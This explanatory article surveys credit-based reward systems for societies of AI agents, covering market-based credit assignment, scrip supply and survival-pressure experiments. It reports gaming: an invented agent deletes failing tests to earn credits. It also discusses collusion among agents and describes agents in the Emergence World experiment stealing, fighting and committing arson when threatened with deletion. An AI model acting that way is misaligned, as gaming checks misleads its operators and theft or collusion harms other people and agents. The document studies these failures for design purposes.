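# Credit-based reward systems in societies of AI agents: incentives, gaming and collusion

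## What is an AI society that runs on credits?

A credit-based AI society is a group of AI agents that share an environment and must earn credits to pay for what they need. An agent here is an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM) with tools and some memory, that chooses its own actions over many steps. Agents earn credits for certain kinds of work, and a shared ledger records every balance and transaction. In some of these societies, an agent stops running when its balance reaches zero. The operator, meaning the people who run the system and set its purpose, uses credits for roughly the same reason a firm uses wages. If agents are rewarded for the right work, nobody has to direct each one at every step, but designing rewards that achieve this is most of the difficulty.

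### The parts

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) is a small simulation with all the parts of a credit-based society. It has five small language models as agents, and the credit is "energy". On each simulated day an agent picks one action: attempt an exam question, donate energy to another agent, or idle for a flat 10 units. Under the issuance rule, which determines who receives new credits and for what, a correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 energy depending on difficulty. Wrong answers earn nothing, and agents who solve the same question split the reward.

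Agents spend energy to run their models. Each call uses k · T · S^α energy, where T is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates, S is its size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. An agent with a 4-billion-parameter model that generates 5,000 tokens on an easy question uses 150 energy, for a net gain of 50 if its answer is right. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the same number of tokens uses 225 energy, so the agent loses 25 even if its answer is right. An agent with no energy left deactivates until someone donates energy to it.

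The operator of this world judges work against an answer key. Most work that people want has no answer key, so the operator has to find another way to judge it, such as running a test suite or asking a customer or another agent.

In an invented example, an operator wants the bugs in a piece of software fixed and runs three agents, A, B and C, each starting with 10 credits. Each agent pays 4 credits a round to run. Under the issuance rule, an agent earns 10 credits for every bug report it closes with the automatic tests passing, and nothing else checks the work. A is good at fixing bugs. C cannot fix anything but reads error logs well, so A pays it 3 credits a round to read them. B achieves nothing in round 1. In round 2 it deletes two failing tests, closes two bug reports and collects 20 credits.

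| Round | Agent | Opening balance | Issued | Running cost | Transfers | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | +10 | −4 | −3 | 13 |
| 1 | B | 10 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | C | 10 | 0 | −4 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | A | 13 | +10 | −4 | −3 | 16 |
| 2 | B | 6 | +20 | −4 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | C | 9 | 0 | −4 | +3 | 8 |

The accounts balance, since 30 starting credits plus 40 issued minus 24 spent leaves 46. But the richest agent has only done damage, and C, whose work A thinks is worth paying for, is losing one credit a round and will stop in eight more rounds.

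Ledgers in actual experiments can balance just as well. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) ran 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese lakeside town. Total money equalled the sum of the agents' balances in all 41,328 hourly snapshots across 91 runs. This is a very good check on the bookkeeping, and B's ledger would also pass it.

### Credits, reputation and training reward

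Reputation is a record of past conduct that affects an agent's future dealings. Unlike credits, it is not spent when used. After A shows a buyer its record of a hundred good fixes, A still has the record. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such records machine-readable. A marketplace would cryptographically sign a statement that a seller completed a transaction, and the seller would keep the statement. A later buyer would check the signature and rely on the statement only if the buyer trusted the marketplace.

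An agent with a good record can charge more, so its record can affect its balance. But a balance is a poor substitute for a record, because a buyer can't tell from B's 22 credits whether to hire B. Agents often enter the market with no record at all or, in the words of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), "with no reputation to lose".

Credits can also be confused with reward in the machine-learning sense, a number that a training procedure uses to alter the model. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, each action gets a score, and the procedure adjusts the agent's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The agent's resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Developers train language models this way too. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers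 use its scores to train the first model. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) classes such training as an internal incentive and distinguishes it from the external incentives that arise when agents deal with one another. Credits are external incentives, so collecting the 20 credits doesn't change any parameter in B's model. But B's next prompt gives a balance of 22, and its memory may now hold a note that deleting tests worked.

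That difference decides what an operator needs to know in order to predict behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent carries its history of reward in its parameters, so a forecaster wants the payoffs and the training history. A language-model agent responds to whatever text is in front of it. It can react to a new issuance rule in the very next round, with no learning at all, and if the operator wipes its memory, whatever it picked up from being paid goes too. (An operator can of course use the ledger as training data, at which point credits become training reward and the distinction disappears.)

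The wording of the prompt can greatly change how agents behave. Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximize either their own energy or the total energy of all agents, and kept prices and pay the same. No agent donated when told to maximize its own energy, but when the goal was total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations and three others spent between 3% and 13%. The percentages are rough because they come from five runs of 30 rounds with very small models, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between zero and 29%. Personas have a similar effect. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) found that the identities given to four agents changed their behaviour while payoffs and available actions stayed fixed.

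Even the choice of unit may affect how agents behave. In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes nothing. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this on five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both betray. Across ten payoff scales and five languages, cooperation changed with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When every payoff shown was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. An operator who turns 10 credits into 1,000 for readability should probably test the agents again.

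Payoffs still matter. When Hansen and colleagues removed the surcharge on larger models, no agent ran out of energy and donations stopped under both versions of the sentence. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that pair participants according to their stated preferences. It reports that LLM agents often behave more like the self-interested actor of economic theory than humans do, telling the truth when the rules make that the best strategy, though the strength of the effect depended on the model and prompt. Explaining the rules also helps. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), descriptions of how payoffs depend on events and of what the rules reward produced large, consistent improvements in play, while describing the same payoffs as gains or losses did not.

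Studies disagree on how much memory affects agents' behavior. When each of Hansen and colleagues' agents maximized its own energy, hard questions made up 57% of attempts without memory and 38% with it, because agents without memory no longer knew how often they had failed. In Regmi and colleagues' town, deleting memory had no detectable effect on any outcome, whereas swapping the underlying model changed every outcome measured. The memory test used only six matched starting points, compared with nine for the model swap, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the underlying model is the first thing to check when predicting how a credit society will behave.

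### From purpose to credit

B's trick worked because credits are only indirectly tied to the operator's purpose, which is working software. The operator can't reward that purpose directly, so they pick a measure of it (bug reports closed with tests passing), and the issuance rule converts the measure into credits. The operator then hopes the credits will change what agents do.

A measure can fail to capture the purpose behind it. Software that passes its tests usually works, but an agent may find that deleting a test is easier than fixing a bug. This is an example of gaming, which means obtaining credits without serving the purpose, whether by meeting the issuance rule or by defeating it. Tomašev and colleagues expect this problem even in economies built around an explicit public mission. They emphasize how designers break a mission into sub-tasks, because each sub-task needs its own measure.

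A sound measure can still give inaccurate readings. In the marketplace described in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the platform never observes whether a seller was honest and sees only a noisy, biased stream of complaints. The paper also cautions that a penalty tuned to deter a perfectly rational cheat may not deter a seller that is a prompt-sensitive language model.

Credits can also reach the wrong agent. The issuance rule gave C nothing for reading logs, so C's only income from that work was whatever A chose to pay. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to be shared along the whole chain of contributors. If Agent 1 answers a user with help from Agent 2, which relied on Agent 3, each would get a share based on how useful it was. They do not offer a way to measure usefulness, which seems to be the hard part.

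Agents may also receive credits correctly without changing their behavior. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents out of 100. After 311 simulated hours, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money, and their extra spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is hard to steer agents with credits they have no particular use for, which helps explain why several designers make agents pay for their own continued running with credits.

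### Payoffs, equilibria and repeated games

Game theory has terms for describing what happens when agents' earnings depend on one another. A payoff is what an agent gets from a combination of its own choice and everyone else's. Suppose two agents in the Energy Society can each answer either of the last two questions, one worth 500 energy and the other 200. Ignoring the energy spent on thinking, if both pick the larger question, they split the reward and get 250 each. If they pick different questions, one gets 500 and the other 200.

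An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is an equilibrium for both agents to pick the larger question, because switching to the smaller one would cut an agent's payoff from 250 to 200. If they took one question each, the agent earning 200 could get 250 by switching to the larger question, so that division is not an equilibrium. The agents therefore earn 500 in total instead of the available 700, and the operator gets the larger question answered twice and the smaller one not at all.

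In a repeated game, the same agents meet again and can react to what happened before. They can take turns at the larger question, averaging 350 each. An agent that breaks the arrangement on its off-turn gains 50 once, but if its partner then goes back to competing every time, it loses an average of 100 a round from then on. Turn-taking can therefore last without a contract, provided the agents expect to keep meeting. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to keep the arrangement in that round, which removes the reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theory alone does not determine which one a group will reach.

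Language-model agents may not reason their way to any of this. Anthropic describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, badly hurting their own scores. Equilibrium analysis is based on what one player gains by deviating alone, but copies of one model tend to deviate together.

### When cooperation is the problem

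Turn-taking helped the operator in that example because more questions got answered. But if two sellers bidding for contracts took turns putting in the only serious bid, the buyer would pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of agent groups into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, as with the two sellers, agents cooperate when nobody outside the group wants them to.

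Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition, but that it generally means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. Lawyers and economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. These concepts fit AI loosely, because it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and two agents can act together without communicating if they share a common origin. Agents may also collude because they share the same wrong goal, without being natural rivals who overcame a temptation to compete.

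Collusion in a credit society is usefully defined as coordination between agents, secret or not, that benefits them at the expense of the operator, the buyers or the other agents. Collusion is tacit when agents sustain it by watching and responding to one another's moves, without an explicit agreement.

### What exists and what people have only proposed

Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody builds it on purpose, and emergent if it arises because many people deploy agents that begin to trade. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. The Energy Society is intentional and almost perfectly impermeable, since energy buys nothing outside it. They think the world is moving towards the opposite, an emergent and highly permeable economy that would amount to AI agents joining the existing one.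 They worry that problems could spread between the two, and cite as a precedent the flash crash of 2010, which many attribute to automated trading programs. One buffer they suggest is a separate currency for agents. They concede that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and that no single operator controls how permeable the overall agent economy becomes.

Whether any of these groups deserves the name "society" depends on how much the word has to carry. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, require four properties:

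- **Individualized objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests even against those of the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program fail this test.
- **Rules and governance.** Agents act under shared constraints, which agents scattered across the open internet lack.
- **Autonomy.** The agents make the decisions. Trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy do not qualify.
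- **Scale and complexity.** A large population interacts over a long time, so two or three haggling agents are too few.

Lee and colleagues argue that no valid AI society exists yet by this standard. The Energy Society is far too small, and the one changed sentence in its cooperative version arguably removes individualized objectives as well. This standard looks too strict for studying credits, since B cheated a test suite without needing a population, and two agents are enough to collude. The looser sense, any group of agents with a shared ledger, covers the systems that researchers have built.

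Most of these societies are simulations. They include the five-agent Energy Society, the 100-agent town and the platform on which Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran worlds of ten agents on compute credits for 15 days. Outside the laboratory, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many more agents, but Lee and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from its public traces how much of the activity comes from the agents and how much from users prompting them. Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare", though some already traded million-dollar assets. In August 2026, Anthropic still described true multiagent systems as in their infancy.

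Some of the infrastructure for a larger economy exists, including protocols such as Agent2Agent that let agents from different makers exchange requests. Much of the rest of what Tomašev and colleagues describe is still a proposal, such as dedicated agent currencies, credit passed back along a chain of helpers, auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, and whole agent markets dedicated to a public mission.

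## How can credits get a group of agents to do useful work?

Most useful jobs take several steps, and an operator can often judge only the finished result. Paying every agent that took part also rewards the useless ones, and paying only the last agent gives the others nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing the payment according to how useful each agent was, which requires a way to measure usefulness. One possible measure, which machine-learning researchers have worked on since the 1980s, is the price the next agent will pay to take over the job.

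### How a chain of payments works

Only one agent at a time has the right to work on the job. Before each step, agents bid for that right. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that held the right before it, then takes the step. The first winner pays the operator instead. The agent that completes the job collects the operator's payment.

Suppose an operator pays 30 credits for a bug fix. A bids 5 for the right to find the fault, B bids 12 for the right to write a patch, and C bids 20 for the right to test the patch and submit it.

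| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to the operator | 12 from B | 7 |
| B | 12 to A | 20 from C | 8 |
| C | 20 to B | 30 from the operator | 10 |

The profits come to 25 credits, which is the operator's 30 minus the 5 that A paid at the start. The operator only had to judge the finished fix. B judged A's work by bidding 12 to continue from it. If A had named the wrong file, B would have had no reason to bid, and A would have lost its 5 credits.

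Suppose C submits a fix that doesn't work. The operator pays nothing, so C loses the 20 credits it paid B, while A and B keep their profits. If C started with 50 credits, two failures leave it with 10, too little to bid 20 again. An agent that sometimes fails can still survive if it bids low enough. At a bid of 20, C breaks even if it succeeds two times in three. If it succeeds only half the time, the right to act is worth 15 credits to it, so it loses an average of 5 credits per job until it runs out.

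C's exit also hurts B. If the best replacement for C bids only 10, B loses 2 credits a job. That is unfair to B if its patches were good, but it is the right result if nobody can turn them into a working fix. Payments from a single job can't distinguish the two cases, but payments over many jobs can, because a competent replacement for C would make money on good patches and rivals would soon bid the price back up.

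All of this depends on the operator's final check. If the operator pays whenever the tests pass, an agent that deletes failing tests can outbid every honest agent for the last step.

### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

John Holland introduced this way of passing payments back along a chain in the 1980s and named it the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes the method. Holland's agents were simple rules, each with a condition, a message to post when the condition held, and a number for its strength. Rules whose conditions matched the current messages made bids based on their strength. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the rules that had set up their conditions one step earlier. A rule could therefore earn credit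 for helping to bring about a reward even if it was never active when the reward arrived.

Holland's systems never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, according to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000). *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes two fixes. Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents set their own bids and required that credits be conserved, and Eric Baum then added strict property rights. Baum named his system the Hayek machine, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect.

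According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), the price of an agent's services in the first Hayek machine comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent. The auction selects the agent with the highest estimate, and a newcomer can enter only if it is more useful than its direct competitors.

In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested in 2000, each agent is a short computer program with a balance. It simulates its own action, estimates the value of the result and bids that estimate or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. Agents with more than ten times the standard starting capital create mutated copies of themselves, fund them and take about a tenth of their profits. Every agent pays a tiny tax on the instructions it runs. The system removes any agent whose balance falls below its starting capital and returns any remaining balance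 to its creator.

The Hayek machine's main test was a puzzle in which the agents must copy a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. The only reward comes when the copy is complete. Starting from random programs, the machine learned to solve almost all random puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

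### Conservation of money and property rights

Baum and Durdanovic attribute these results to two conditions. Conservation of money means that whatever one agent pays, another receives. Property rights mean that everything has an owner and nobody can take it without the owner's consent. In the Hayek machine, the winner of the most recent auction owns the whole puzzle. Only the owner can act on it, collect the reward or sell it. An owner who doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays the bid to itself.

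When both conditions hold, payments between agents cancel out, and the group can gain only what the outside world pays it. A newcomer can therefore profit only by increasing that total or by trading with agents that lose money, and those agents eventually go broke. Over time, the survivors should be the agents that help bring in reward.

Baum and Durdanovic also broke the conditions on purpose. When they let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit the source of the money instead of solving puzzles. Suppose, for example, that a faulty ledger gives the seller 12 credits whenever the buyer pays 10. Two agents could then sell a job back and forth forever, gaining 2 credits between them on each sale, without ever finishing it. When the tax on computing was too high, the economy lost money too quickly and collapsed into essentially random agents. This matters to operators who charge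 agents for running, because the charge removes credits in the same way.

Holland's systems lacked clear property rights because many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward. A rule could profit just by being active at payment time, even if it made the result worse. Baum and Durdanovic tested a subtler violation of property rights by choosing each auction's winner at random, with higher bids getting better odds. An owner could then lose the puzzle to a lower bidder, no matter how much it bid. With this one change, the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

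Theft and tampering with the ledger would break these conditions too. Baum had little reason to worry about either, because his programs could only look at blocks, move them, do arithmetic and declare the puzzle finished. A language-model agent with access to a computer can do much more, so both are a greater concern.

Even with both conditions in place, the Hayek machine was fragile. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five agents known to solve the block puzzle, the system reached stacks of 20 within 800 puzzles. Letting those agents have children, even exact copies, slowed it down a lot, probably because newcomers always won their first auctions. When the system had to find its own agents, it usually stalled at stacks of about 5. Kwee and colleagues had simplified the agents and changed the reward,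 which may explain part of the failure.

An agent that pays its own bid in an auction has a reason to bid less than the job is worth, which makes the price a poorer measure of the previous agent's work. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that under a different auction, the best solution for the whole group is also an equilibrium. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* describes work that gets this result from a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding lower can't reduce what the winner pays, so an agent has no reason to bid less than the job is worth. The proof doesn't rule out worse equilibria or show that a group of agents will find the good one.

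### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) applies the Hayek machine to language models. All the agents in a population run on the same model, whose parameters never change, but their prompts differ. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to wake up in the current situation and another for deciding what to do, as well as a balance and a fixed bid.

At each step, every agent reads the current state of the task and decides whether to wake up. The highest bidder among those that wake up pays the previous winner and acts. The last agent to act collects a reward for the outcome. Agents pay rent at regular intervals, and the system removes those that run out of credits. If an agent runs out during a training task, the system also restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again.

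The system creates new agents by making small changes to the richest agent's prompts, which preserves what works, and by rewriting the prompts of failed or poor agents to correct their mistakes. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest rival at the first step where it wakes up, so it always wins its first auction. Its bid never changes after that.

Each agent's bid is fixed, so bids adjust through selection rather than bargaining. Agents that bid too much go broke, while those that bid too little make money and have offspring that bid slightly more and displace them. Let V be what the right to act in some recurring situation is worth to the best possible agent, and let ε be the most by which a newcomer can overbid its rivals. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up between V − ε and V, provided that payoffs don't change over time and good newcomers keep appearing.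 In their experiments, the fixed-bid rule worked better than letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, or tying bids to wealth.

The language models in this economy don't bargain. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article for the Kempner Institute at Harvard, describes the agents as estimating how well suited they are to a task and bidding accordingly, but in the published system they decide only whether to wake up. Credits determine which prompts survive and reproduce. The experiment doesn't address whether a language model would work harder or better for credits.

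Qi and colleagues limited most of their agents and compared the population with agents that had no such limits. In the math test, each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. In financial research, each could use only one of four tools. The comparison systems included ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and GEA, a group of unrestricted agents that share experience and evolve without a market.

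| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Competition math, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research, 20 test questions | 60.0% after training | 45.0% ReAct, 50.0% GEA, 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Scientific research, 20 test questions | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | GEA: 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
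| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 ReAct, 80.2 for a specialized search method |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930 for OpenEvolve, an evolving coding agent |

The headline math result comes from Llama's best run, which rose from 15.9% to 57.0% and beat the single agent's 51.9%. The average run scored 8 points below the single agent. The Gemma result is probably from a best run too, since it is reported alongside Llama's. The starting score was low partly because the researchers gave the agents so little room to write, so some of the improvement comes from learning to work around that limit.

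Other results are more encouraging but rest on little data. With 20 test questions, the lead of 60% over 50% in finance is a difference of two questions, and the best science result is four correct answers against one. The cloud result looks stronger, because the economy's average cost over three attempts was well below OpenEvolve's, and it took 30 rounds of improvement where OpenEvolve took 300. A group of agents that made the same number of attempts without evolving lowered the cost only to 999.

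Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy in the finance test to see which ones mattered. The full system averaged 52.5% in this comparison.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without rewriting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20. Removing either source of new agents lowered it far more. So there is much better evidence for using credits to choose which agents to keep and copy than for using auctions to choose which agent acts next.

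Records of individual runs show how this selection changed the agents. In science, an early success took ten steps, with separate agents repeatedly checking the work of the agent that did the derivations. That agent's descendants gradually acquired instructions to do the checks themselves, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting answers back into the equations. A later task took only three steps, although the population had grown from 12 agents to 14. In the cloud task, the agents that requested expensive evaluations acquired instructions to run cheap checks first.

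Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance economy to test whether one versatile agent would take over. It multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent while the specialists kept multiplying. Qi and colleagues think its prompt had filled up with general cautions, while the specialists' prompts had become precise about one kind of work.

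The researchers have not compared the economy with a single agent given the same total amount of computing, which matters because every agent runs the model at every step to decide whether to wake up. John reports that they plan to make this comparison, and that their societies have had only 10 to 17 agents so far. The agents could not choose their bids, so the experiments did not test strategic bidding. Qi and colleagues analyze collusion only in theory. They show that bankruptcy will eliminate a colluding group if every part of it that might survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. A group that at least breaks even can persist, or even become a monopoly.

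### How many credits should there be?

In the Hayek machine, an agent can't bid more than it holds. If it values a job at 20 credits but has only 8, it may lose the job to a worse agent. The number of credits in circulation can therefore affect who works, and whether anyone does. Qi and colleagues varied that number only indirectly, by changing rent and rewards. Multiplying rent by 10, or rewards by 0.2 or 4, reduced average math accuracy from 43.9% to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

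Economists and computer scientists have studied this question for scrip, a private currency valid only within one system. Harvard used scrip in the 1960s to allocate computer time, and designers of file-sharing networks later used it to discourage people from downloading without uploading. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) begins with a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington, where each coupon bought half an hour of care. At first there were too few coupons, so couples stayed home to save them, and nobody else could earn any. The cooperative issued more, and couples started going out again. Then it issued too many, so most couples felt rich and nobody wanted to babysit.

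*An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) models a system in which agents pay each other credits for services. In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants a service, and the others decide whether to volunteer. The requester pays one credit to a randomly chosen volunteer, who does the work. The requester gains utility γ from the service, and the worker loses a smaller amount, α, by providing it. An agent with no credits gets no service.

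The best strategy is then approximately a threshold, meaning that the agent volunteers only while its balance is below some number k. A credit is worth having because it will buy a service later. The more credits an agent already holds, the longer it will take to need one more, and the less that extra credit is worth today. The threshold is the largest balance k for which

α ≤ γ · E[d^J],

where d is slightly less than 1 and measures how much a benefit loses value with each round of waiting, J is the number of rounds until an agent that starts with k credits runs out, and E denotes the average over chance. If working costs a tenth of what a service is worth, an agent keeps volunteering until the wait shrinks the value of the extra credit to a tenth.

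Suppose ten agents each hold 5 credits and have a threshold of 5, so they volunteer only when their balance is below 5. Nobody volunteers, so nobody can buy a service and no balance ever falls. No work gets done, although every agent can afford a service. If the operator removes one credit from one agent, that agent will start volunteering.

Too few credits cause the opposite problem. For a large population of identical agents whose threshold stays at 5, the model's formula for the long-run distribution of credits gives these results:

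| Average credits per agent | Agents with no credits | Agents at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 2% | 48% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

Agents with no credits can't buy, and agents at the threshold won't work. In a large population, the first problem matters more, because one willing worker is enough to fill a request. The system can do well even with half its agents refusing work. Its total benefit per round is roughly (1 − ζ)(γ − α), where ζ is the share of agents with no credits. Adding credits lowers ζ and raises the total benefit, until there are so many credits that work suddenly stops.

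In practice, work stops before the average reaches 5, because agents lower their thresholds as credits become more plentiful. When many agents are refusing work, the few that are willing can earn a credit quickly, so they need smaller reserves. They then lower their thresholds, which further reduces the number of willing workers. Kash and colleagues prove that above a critical average, the only threshold equilibrium is the one where nobody works, which they call a monetary crash.

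An earlier version of the analysis, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007), advises designers to "keep adding money until the system is about to experience a monetary crash". The 2012 version suggests stopping somewhat short of that, which seems wiser because slightly too much money makes every request fail, while slightly too little makes only a few more fail.

Operators can also adjust the price of a service instead of the number of credits. In the model, doubling the price has the same effect as halving every balance. This makes newcomers easy to handle, because they can join with no credits and the operator can lower the price to keep the ratio of the average balance to the price right. If newcomers received credits on joining, agents could leave and rejoin to collect them again. Letting prices move freely should prevent a crash, because prices would rise instead, but it can lead to speculation,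 booms and busts.

Altruists and hoarders change how many credits the system needs. Altruists, who work even for those who can't pay, have the same effect as extra credits. Kash and colleagues give an example in which each agent can do 1% of jobs, makes about one request a day, and loses a tenth as much utility by doing a job as it gains by having one done. About 1,145 altruists are then enough that everyone else does best by refusing all work, however large the population is. Hoarders, who value credits for their own sake, have the opposite effect because their savings are effectively out of circulation.

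Collusion usually helps in this model. A group that pools its credits can buy services for members who have run out. Its members also work less often, which makes it easier for outsiders to earn credits. This result depends on the fixed price, which prevents colluding agents from overcharging. Kash and colleagues suggest that loans could provide much of the same benefit if the operator can prevent abuse.

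### Do language-model agents fit the theory?

Nobody has shown that language-model agents use thresholds like these, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. The threshold model assumes that work is a burden, but a language model trained to be helpful may volunteer whatever its balance, which would make it an altruist in the threshold model's terms. A few agents like the donors in the Energy Society could change how many credits a small society needs.

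The model also assumes that agents value credits only for the services they buy. If an agent stops running when its balance reaches zero, it has another reason to save, and its threshold may be much higher or may not exist. Agents with little use for credits, like those in Regmi and colleagues' town, also keep them out of circulation. An operator who follows the theory without checking for either problem would issue too few credits.

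Each agent sets its threshold by weighing a cost today against a later benefit, and the theory assumes that every agent does this consistently. Changing only the scale of payoffs can change how language models behave, so doubling the price and halving every balance may affect them differently, even though the two are equivalent in the theory.

Kash and colleagues also assume a large population in which agents' abilities to do a given job are independent. If each agent can do 1% of jobs, 1,000 willing agents can fill more than 99.99% of requests, but ten can fill fewer than 10%. Copies of the same language model are likely to fail at the same jobs, so adding more of them may help less than the theory predicts. Kash and colleagues' model also assumes that requesters can't choose their workers and that every worker who takes a job does it properly. Real buyers would want to choose workers by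 reputation, because language models often do jobs badly.

Finally, the total number of credits in the model never changes, while most AI societies create credits when they pay agents for work and destroy them when they charge agents for running. In these societies, the total can drift towards a shortage or a crash without anyone deciding to change it. An operator can tell the two problems apart by recording why each request failed. If requesters can't pay, there are too few credits or the wrong agents hold them. If requesters can pay but capable agents don't volunteer, there may be too many credits.

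## How do agents behave when they must earn credits to keep running?

In the scrip model, an agent works because a credit will buy it a service later. Agents in several newer experiments have a more urgent reason to work, because one that earns too little stops running or drops out of the market. This pressure might make agents work hard and spend carefully, or it might lead them to steal or to undercut one another. Both kinds of behavior appear in the experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of either comes from the credits.

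### A town where credits buy energy

In Emergence World, a simulated town that Akkil and colleagues built at the company Emergence AI, every agent has an energy level that falls constantly. The system deletes agents whose energy reaches zero, and their prompt includes a warning about this in capital letters. Each agent starts with 3 credits and has to go home and spend credits to recharge.

The main source of new credits is a grant. At regular intervals, agents pitch their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves it. A pitch must link to evidence, such as a blog post or a program's log, and voters may choose nobody. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim holds, up to 10 credits, and everyone nearby knows who did it.

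Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days, with the same roles, rules and starting balances. Each of four worlds used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent holds everything.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Violations | Gini | Credits given away per agent per day |
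|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% of actions | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within 4 days | 4.6% of actions | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 0.4% of actions | – | – |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, about 1.4% of actions | 0.59 | 4.44 |

Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as violations. Press reports gave different numbers, with 183 crimes for the Grok world in Fortune (2026) and 683 for the Gemini world in Gizmodo, which noted that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime. Both figures match the company's website, where Akkil and colleagues also gave 352 for the mixed world, compared with 237 in their paper. The paper's figures are safer to use because it defines what it counts, although its breakdown by agent includes at least one threat, which the definition excludes. Its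 appendix gives much larger totals, such as 1,018 for Gemini, but these are the unchecked output of a language model that also counted failed attempts and mentions of past crimes.

Whether agents survived had little to do with whether they obeyed the rules. Gemini's agents broke the rules most often and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's agents hardly broke any and all died because they didn't do what they needed to do to keep running. They also never voted on a proposal. The threat of deletion can only influence agents that connect it with what to do next, and GPT-5-mini's agents apparently didn't make that connection.

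The Grok agents started fighting within hours, and five of them had committed violations by the end of the first day. Punches can't kill in Emergence World, where agents are removed only if they run out of energy or the town votes them out. But a theft takes credits that the victim needs to recharge, and a fire closes a building, possibly the victim's home, for four hours. The Grok agents may have starved one another in this way, or they may have neglected to earn anything. The published results don't show which.

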